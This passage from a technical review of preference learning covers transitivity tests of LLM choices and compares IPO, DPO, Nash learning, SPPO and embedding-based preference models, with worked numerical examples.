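In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave Tversky's gambles and similar ones to ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. For each wording of the question, they collected 20 answers per pair, half with the two gambles in each order. They then tested weak transitivity and the mixture of rankings using Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence in favour of transitivity.

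Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence of a violation, all of them in versions fine-tuned for chat or instructions. Ten were against the mixture of rankings and one was against weak transitivity. The other versions did not necessarily have sensible preferences, because a model that always picked the gamble shown first would choose each gamble in a pair half the time across the two orders and pass both tests.

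Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether language models choose consistently. Chawla and colleagues reject strong transitivity for nearly every model and task they tested. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, find fewer cycles than the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Their designs differ in almost every respect:

| | Chawla and colleagues | Jee and Shaw |
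| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Seven open-weight models | Eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral |
| Items | 50 each of jokes, pedestrians, cities and isotopes | 200 films |
| Sampling | Default temperature, every pair repeatedly | Temperature 0, 20,000 comparisons for 19,900 possible pairs |
| Prompts | Four wordings, both orders | One main wording, random order |
| Measure | Average shortfall from strong transitivity | Share of triads (sets of three films) that form a cycle |
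| Null model | Win rate is an increasing function of the gap in Borda count | Bradley-Terry with fitted scores |
| Result | More violations than the null | 3.8% to 12.7% cycles, against 16.1% to 19.9% under the null |

Temperature explains much of the difference. It controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and at temperature 0 a model almost always repeats its answer. Jee and Shaw found that repeated answers to the same question agreed 96% to 100% of the time. Their null model treats every comparison as a random draw, and random draws between closely matched films often form cycles. A model that repeats its answers can easily produce fewer cycles. The low cycle count is therefore itself a departure from Bradley-Terry, because the choices are less noisy than Bradley-Terry predicts.

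The remaining cycles are also harder to explain as noise. If a model always repeats its answers, a cycle in its labels is also a cycle in its probabilities. Such a model with cycles in 8% of triads would have about half as many cycles as the null predicts, but no difference model could fit those triads. Some of the cycles may come from the order of the two films, which varied at random.

Jee and Shaw report that violations of strong transitivity were also less frequent than under the null. However, their data contain little information about the sizes of the probabilities, because most observed win rates at temperature 0 are close to 0 or 1.

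Chawla and colleagues sampled each pair repeatedly, so they could detect violations of strong transitivity even where no cycle occurs. They also ran the test separately for each prompt and presentation order. The excess shortfall remained in every case, but its size varied greatly. The median excess was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 9.2 for OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas. The null model is only an approximation, since gaps in Borda count closely track gaps in score only when the scores are close together. The approximation could explain an excess as small as Qwen's, but less easily one as large as OLMo's.

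The items being compared may matter too. Films have widely discussed reputations, and all eight models in Jee and Shaw's study preferred critically acclaimed films to commercial hits that critics had ignored. Pedestrians in the moral dilemmas differ in age, sex, occupation and whether they are crossing legally, so there are more ways for comparisons to conflict. But models also violated strong transitivity on city populations, where a correct order exists. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, triads that included Denver violated strong transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% on average.

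Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model switches between several rankings, as the adviser does. Their mixture model usually predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, and often better, but it does not explain every violation. For Gemma 4 31B on moral dilemmas, the mixture put all its weight on one ranking. A single ranking with random noise satisfies strong transitivity, but Gemma's choices fell short of it by 3.3 percentage points more than the null predicted.

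Prompt wording can also make one model's labels disagree with each other. Jee and Shaw asked for film preferences in three ways, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of about 0.85. When they instead asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with those rankings fell to about 0.3. Mixing the two kinds of prompt is therefore like pooling labels from two annotators with different tastes.

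## Optimising preferences without assuming a score

No single score can reproduce cyclic preferences, so a developer who wants to respect them needs another definition of the best policy. It could be the policy that wins most often against a fixed opponent, or one that no opponent beats more than half the time. Both definitions use the preference probabilities directly, but they require different data and can lead to very different responses.

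### Maximising a function of the preference probability

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, set up a contest between the policy and an opponent distribution μ, normally the policy that generated the responses in the dataset. The policy supplies y, the opponent supplies y', and training aims to

maximise E[ Ψ( p(y≻y'|x) ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

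where Ψ (psi) is any non-decreasing function. They call this objective ΨPO. Averaging over the opponent's responses gives each response a single number,

g(x,y) = E[ Ψ( p(y≻y'|x) ) ], with y' drawn from μ

and the objective becomes the RLHF objective with g as the reward. The optimal policy is therefore proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(g(x,y)/β).

If Ψ(p) is the log-odds of p and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, then Ψ(p) is the difference in reward between the two responses, and g(x,y) is r(x,y) minus the average reward of the responses that y is compared with. That average depends only on the prompt x, so subtracting it doesn't change the optimal policy, which is the one that RLHF and DPO aim for.

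This match need not hold when preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry. If annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 95%, and all three responses are equally common, the gap between neighbouring responses is 1.12 under g but 0.86 under DPO. DPO still has the same optimum as two-stage RLHF in this example. Azar and colleagues prove that this is true for any preferences, provided that the Bradley-Terry fit has a finite solution.

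### Why near-certain preferences defeat the KL penalty

The log-odds function has no upper limit and rises steeply near 1. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. A policy that maximises average log-odds therefore gains more from making a near-certain win more certain than from improving its chances in a close contest.

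If annotators always prefer y to y', the preference probability is 1 and its log-odds are infinite. If these are the only two responses, the KL penalty has no effect, and the optimal policy never produces y', however large β is.

Real preferences are seldom unanimous, but small samples often make them look that way. If 80% of annotators prefer y, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time. A single vote is always unanimous, so DPO has no finite optimum when each pair is judged only once. Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF suffers less because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the fitted rewards finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no reward model to regularise.

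They propose a bounded Ψ instead, and the simplest choice is Ψ(p) = p.

### IPO

With Ψ(p) = p, the number g(x,y) is the response's win rate against μ, written p(y≻μ|x). Azar and colleagues call the resulting method Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO). Its optimal policy satisfies

log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − log( π*(y'|x) / π_ref(y'|x) ) = [ p(y≻μ|x) − p(y'≻μ|x) ] / β

The normaliser cancels here too, and the preferences can have any form. This is consistent with the earlier result that only difference models allow the cancellation, because that result was about writing every preference probability in terms of the policy. IPO needs only the win rates. Ten responses have 45 pairwise probabilities but only ten win rates, and a policy over those responses can always represent the ten win rates.

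The dataset contains votes, not win rates. Write h for the left-hand side of the equation, with y_w as y and y_l as y'. IPO gives h a target of 1/β for each vote in favour of y and 0 for each vote against it. Counting every recorded comparison in both orders gives

(h − 1/β)² + h²

which equals 2(h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant. The loss for one comparison is therefore

( log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2β) )²

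Single votes are enough because h is a difference between a term for y and a term for y'. When the squares are expanded, each term is multiplied only by the average of the votes for its own response, which is that response's win rate. The argument requires both responses to be sampled independently from μ. The reference policy and μ must also give nonzero probability to the same responses, or the loss has many minimisers.

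When the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one is always preferred, IPO's optimal policy produces the preferred response 51% of the time at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 0.1. DPO's optimal policy produces it 100% of the time at all three values. Azar and colleagues also trained small three-response policies on one comparison per pair, with A beating B, B beating C and A beating C. DPO converged to producing only A for every β they tried. IPO's loss has a finite minimum, where the probabilities of A, B and C are 45%, 32% and 23% at β = 1.

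IPO still uses a score. DPO's implicit reward ranks responses by Borda count when pairs are drawn independently, and IPO's is the Borda count itself, up to an additive constant. The two methods therefore put the responses in the same order but space them differently. This casts doubt on one of Azar and colleagues' examples, which has four responses. Three form a cycle in which A beats B 99% of the time, and the fourth, D, beats each of the others 75% of the time. With β = 0.1, they report that IPO ranks D first and DPO ranks A first, which they attribute to the 99% win rate. But if all pairs are equally common, D also has the highest DPO reward, since it wins 75% of its comparisons and A wins about 50%. DPO's ranking of A first must have come from the sampled pairs or the training run.

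The bounded score is a disadvantage when Bradley-Terry does hold. Reward gaps of 4 and 8 produce preference probabilities of 98.2% and 99.97%, which IPO treats as almost equal. If a large gap reflects a large difference in quality, IPO discards most of that information.

*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extends IPO to cases where annotators give two kinds of judgement, such as which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. Its method, PD-IPO, maximises the win rate on the first kind while limiting it on the second. The method has guarantees for finite datasets without assuming Bradley-Terry, and it needs no separate reward or cost model.

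### The winner depends on the opponent

Take the two-thirds cycle again, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and suppose the opponent produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. The win rates are

- A: 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.50
- B: 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.43
- C: 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.57

C comes first because it beats A, which the opponent produces most often. If the opponent mostly produced B, A would come first, and if it mostly produced C, B would come first, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. With a small β, IPO's policy produces whichever response comes first almost exclusively, which makes it easy to beat. For example, an opponent that always produces B wins two-thirds of the time against a policy that always produces C.

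Changing the opponent once does not solve this, because the next winner has the same weakness. A definition independent of any arbitrary opponent has to cover all opponents together.

### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the choice of policy as a game. One player chooses a policy π and the other chooses π'. Each policy writes a response to the same prompt, and a player's payoff is the probability that an annotator prefers that player's response. The aim is the policy with the best worst case:

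maximise over π the minimum over π' of p(π≻π')

The two payoffs add up to 1, and each is linear in each player's probabilities. For a finite set of responses, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 then guarantees that neither player gains by seeing the other's policy before choosing. The game is also symmetric, so its value is one half, which means some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. When both players use that policy, neither can improve by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues (a different Wang from the f-divergence study) with first considering this target in preference learning.

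The equilibrium policy often has to be random. In the cycle, any policy that always gives the same response loses two-thirds of the time to some other response. The policy that gives each response a third of the time wins exactly half its contests against each of A, B and C, and so against any mixture of them.

For language models, Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for each player:

p(π≻π') − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

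They prove that this regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp( p(y≻π|x) / β )

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is IPO's solution with the fixed opponent μ replaced by the policy itself. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, which economists introduced in 1995 to describe players who usually, but not always, choose the better option.

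The table compares the two solutions for the cycle. The reference policy, which is also IPO's opponent, outputs A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. The last column shows the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against the trained policy, excluding KL penalties.

| β | Method | A | B | C | Best opponent's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | IPO | 55% | 9% | 36% | 58% |
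| 0.1 | Nash learning | 47% | 17% | 35% | 55% |
| 0.01 | IPO | 0.4% | Below 0.1% | 99.6% | 67% |
| 0.01 | Nash learning | 34% | 31% | 35% | 50% |

As β falls, IPO concentrates on C and becomes easier to beat, while Nash learning approaches an even split.

Munos and colleagues argue that this also makes Nash learning more stable. They describe three groups of annotators whose pooled choices form a cycle. If the groups make up 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3% of the population, one response has a slightly higher reward under Bradley-Terry. RLHF without a KL penalty then always produces that response, while the Nash policy produces the three responses 34.3%, 34.3% and 31.3% of the time. A tiny change in the population could switch RLHF to another response, but only because the penalty is left out. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, RLHF produces the responses 40%, 33% and 27% of the time,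 and these probabilities also change smoothly with the size of the groups.

### What the algorithms need

Unlike IPO, Nash learning cannot train directly on a fixed dataset, because the opponent changes whenever the policy does, and the policy's new responses need new judgements. Munos and colleagues therefore train a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that annotators prefer the first. With enough data and capacity, its output for a pair is the true preference probability, however often that pair appears in the data. In contrast, a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to cyclic preferences depends on how often each pair appears.

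Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, so it lacks DPO's main convenience of not needing a separate model. The methods below differ in how they use new responses.

| Method | Responses used in training | Source of preferences | How the policy learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IPO | Fixed pairs | Recorded votes | Squared loss on pairs |
| Nash-MD | New, from the policy and a mixture with the reference | Preference model | Reinforcement learning |
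| Online IPO | New pairs from the policy | Preference model | Squared loss on pairs |
| SPPO | Several new responses per prompt | Preference model | Squared loss on each response |
| Direct Nash Optimization, as tested | New responses plus some from GPT-4 | GPT-4 as judge | DPO loss in repeated rounds |

**Nash-MD.** In self-play, the policy learns to produce responses that are preferred to its current ones. If A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, a policy that mostly produces A learns to produce C, then B, then A again. Averaging the policies from all rounds can solve this, but storing many copies of a language model takes a lot of space.

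Nash-MD avoids the need for an average by playing against a mixture of the current policy π_t and the reference policy:

π_mix(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y|x)^(ηβ)

where η is the step size. The next policy is then proportional to π_mix(y|x) exp(η p(y≻π_mix|x)). Munos and colleagues prove that with suitable step sizes the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T+1)). The latest policy converges, so nobody has to keep the earlier ones. The bound is loose, however. With β = 0.1, it takes about 8,000 steps to guarantee a divergence of 0.1, and each step is an exact update over every possible response.

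For text, "Nash Learning from Human Feedback" replaces the exact update with reinforcement learning. It tests several versions on summarising Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. In some versions, the policy trains against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. The version with the least weight on the reference, 0.125, won more than half its comparisons against each of the 13 other models. It beat an RLHF baseline 60% of the time and plain self-play 59% of the time. A policy trained only to beat the reference policy lost to the RLHF baseline 85% of the time.

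That last result is hard to interpret, although it seems to show the danger of a fixed opponent. The policy trained to beat the reference did so less often than the RLHF baseline (94% against 99%), perhaps because training was incomplete or because the preference model and the judge disagreed. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately, and they say they meant the experiment to illustrate Nash learning, not to prove it superior.

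*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that online IPO is a simpler way to reach the same equilibrium. The developer samples both responses from the current policy, has a preference model choose between them, and applies the ordinary IPO loss. IPO finds the best policy against whatever distribution generates the data. When the policy generates its own data, training can stop only at a policy that is the best one against itself, which is the regularised Nash equilibrium.

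Calandriello and colleagues prove that online IPO's average update is identical to that of self-play. Online IPO learns from both responses in a pair, which can make its updates less noisy. It can also cycle, as self-play tends to. Their variant IPO-MD counters this by sampling from a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, as Nash-MD does.

Training DPO online does not turn it into Nash learning. Suppose 73% of annotators prefer A to B, the reference policy gives each response a probability of one half, and β = 1. Online DPO and RLHF then produce A 73% of the time, while the regularised Nash policy produces it 56% of the time. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, with two responses, the RLHF and Nash solutions differ unless annotators are evenly split. Replacing RLHF with Nash learning can therefore change the policy even when the Bradley-Terry assumption holds exactly.

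**SPPO.** Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, drop the reference penalty and start from a classic update for games:

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp( η p(y≻π_t|x) ) / Z(x)

The normaliser Z(x) is back. DPO would remove it by subtracting one response from another, but Wu and colleagues want to avoid a loss that constrains only the gap. They set log Z(x) to η/2 instead, since a policy's average win rate against itself is one half. The loss for one response is

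( log( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − η ( p̂(y≻π_t|x) − ½ ) )²

where p̂ is the response's average win rate against other samples from the policy, according to the preference model. A response that wins more than half the time should become more likely, and one that wins less than half the time should become less likely.

The approximation is good when η is small or the win rates are close together. Suppose half of a policy's probability is on responses that win 70% of the time and half on responses that win 30% of the time. With η = 1, log Z(x) is 0.52 and the approximation is 0.50. With η = 10, log Z(x) is 6.3 and the approximation is 5. Meeting every target would then make the probabilities add up to 3.8, so no policy can minimise the loss for every response at once.

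Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with SPPO, using 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters. Without labels from a stronger model, they reached length-controlled win rates of 28.5% and 38.8%, respectively, against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. Repeated rounds of DPO or IPO tended to hurt performance on other benchmarks, while SPPO's gains were more consistent. These results support SPPO as a training method, but they do not show that either policy is near a Nash equilibrium, since nobody searched for an opponent that beats it.

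On the cycle, the exact update behind SPPO moves the policy further from the even split at every step, unless it is already there, and only the average policy over many rounds converges. Some later algorithms aim to make the final policy converge. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses a trial step to predict the opponent's next move before making the real update, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) works through a series of regularised games. Both measure success by how well the strongest opponent does against the trained policy, as in the table above.

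*S-SPPO* (2026) argues that SPPO's targets can be too large. A preference model can assign a large margin to two responses with nearly the same meaning, and SPPO then pushes their probabilities far apart. *S-SPPO* proposes adjusting each margin according to how similar the two responses are in meaning.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) approximates the same update, but uses pairs of responses to cancel Z(x) and fits the difference between their win rates. According to Wu and colleagues, the tested version used the ordinary DPO loss in repeated rounds instead of the loss the paper derives. Its developers built the pairs from scores that GPT-4 gave each response. Such scores always give a consistent ranking, so good results from this version are not evidence that handling cycles helps.

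### A preference model built from embeddings

A network that reads two responses together can represent any preferences, but it has to be run on every pair. Comparing 10 responses takes 45 evaluations, or 90 if the developer checks both orders. The result can also change with the order. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes both problems with the General Preference Model (GPM), which reads each response once and turns it into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A fixed formula then combines two embeddings into the log-odds that one response is preferred to the other.

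With two numbers per response, (a, b) for y and (a', b') for y', the log-odds that annotators prefer y are

ab' − a'b

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so their order cannot affect which one is preferred. If b is always 1, the formula reduces to a − a', which is the Bradley-Terry model with a as the reward.

Letting both numbers vary allows cycles. If two embeddings are drawn as arrows of length ℓ from the origin, the log-odds equal ℓ² times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three such arrows spaced 120 degrees apart therefore give the same log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A. When ℓ is about 0.89, each of these is log 2, which reproduces the two-thirds cycle.

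Longer embeddings add up several such terms. Zhang and colleagues prove that embeddings with 2k numbers can represent any preferences among k responses. Their own embeddings had at most eight numbers, so the theorem does not show that their model can represent every possible set of preferences over all texts.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on cyclic preferences using four datasets they built from UltraFeedback. In one cycle, for example, honest answers beat truthful ones, truthful ones beat helpful ones, and helpful ones beat honest ones. GPM predicted all the test comparisons correctly. A ranking of three responses can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so a Bradley-Terry model can score at most about 67% if the three pairs are equally common. The four Bradley-Terry models scored between 50% and 63%, which Zhang and colleagues compare to random guessing, but three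 of them were close to the 67% maximum.

They then trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | Best GPM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 91.9% |

The gain is much smaller for the larger model. It also includes some luck, because Zhang and colleagues tried four embedding sizes and reported the best result in the table. The gain need not come from cycles, since extra numbers might make the network easier to train.

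GPM scores pairs of responses, but training a policy still requires one number per response, so GPM cannot replace the reward in DPO's derivation. Zhang and colleagues get that number by averaging a response's log-odds of being preferred over each of an opponent's responses, which is ΨPO with Ψ as the log-odds. They limit the length of the embeddings so that the log-odds stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy.

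Policies trained with GPM were not clearly better than those trained with Bradley-Terry. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B using two methods and two sizes of preference model, with three rounds for each combination. On AlpacaEval 2, GPM gave a higher raw win rate than Bradley-Terry in all 12 comparisons, but a lower one in 10 of them after correction for length. The GPM policies wrote longer answers, in one case averaging 3,249 tokens against 1,969, and this seems to have raised their raw win rates.

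### How much cycles matter, and what an equilibrium protects

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, give the strongest theoretical case for abandoning rewards. They require only that a reward score the majority's choice higher in every pair, and they assume no link function. If there are no ties, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. They prove that if at least three annotators each rank n responses at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. This holds when all rankings are equally likely, and also when some responses tend to rank higher, as long as that tendency stays within fixed limits.

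The conclusion depends on who the annotators are. The random rankings follow the Plackett–Luce formula, so pairwise probabilities in the wider population fit Bradley-Terry exactly. The cycles appear because a small panel has noisy majorities on many closely matched pairs. If the panel is a sample, the cycles are sampling error and a reward fitted to enough annotators would be correct, but if the policy has to serve only those few people, the cycles are real. The theorem therefore does not show that cycles are common in a large population.

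Liu and colleagues also study when Nash learning produces more than one response. Again assuming no ties, they prove that as the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when that response beats every other by a majority. Such a response is called a Condorcet winner, and the result holds even if preferences among the other responses form a cycle. With three annotators, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of responses, so with many responses the Nash policy almost always mixes several.

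They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, which is only partly right. The policy mixes responses when preferences form a cycle, and disagreement alone is not enough. If A and B are the only responses and 51% of annotators prefer A to B, the Nash policy without a penalty always produces A. Even within a cycle, the policy can exclude some responses. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which the equilibrium policy produces three equally often and never produces the fourth, although the fourth beats one of the others two-thirds of the time.

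The Condorcet winner is not always the better choice. In another example from Liu and colleagues, two annotators rank the responses A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C beats both others by three votes to two, so Nash learning selects it. A has the highest overall win rate, so RLHF without a penalty selects A. Liu and colleagues count this in favour of Nash learning, although two of the five annotators rank C last and none rank A last.

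Win rates also don't measure how much better one response is than another. Munos and colleagues point out that maximising reward and maximising the win rate can favour different policies, even under Bradley-Terry. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 20 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy has twice the average reward but wins only 34% of comparisons with the first. A developer would prefer the second policy for its rare but very valuable answers, or the first to satisfy most users.

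A defender of Nash learning can answer that the size of a reward is inferred from a link function that may be wrong, while annotators can verify a win rate. The bounds on lost average utility also favour Nash learning when preferences vary between people. But Nash learning depends just as heavily on its preference model, which is often a language model with its own inconsistencies. Liu and colleagues add that their results describe full optimisation over many responses. In practice, annotators compare only a few responses and developers stop training early, so RLHF policies usually collapse only partly.
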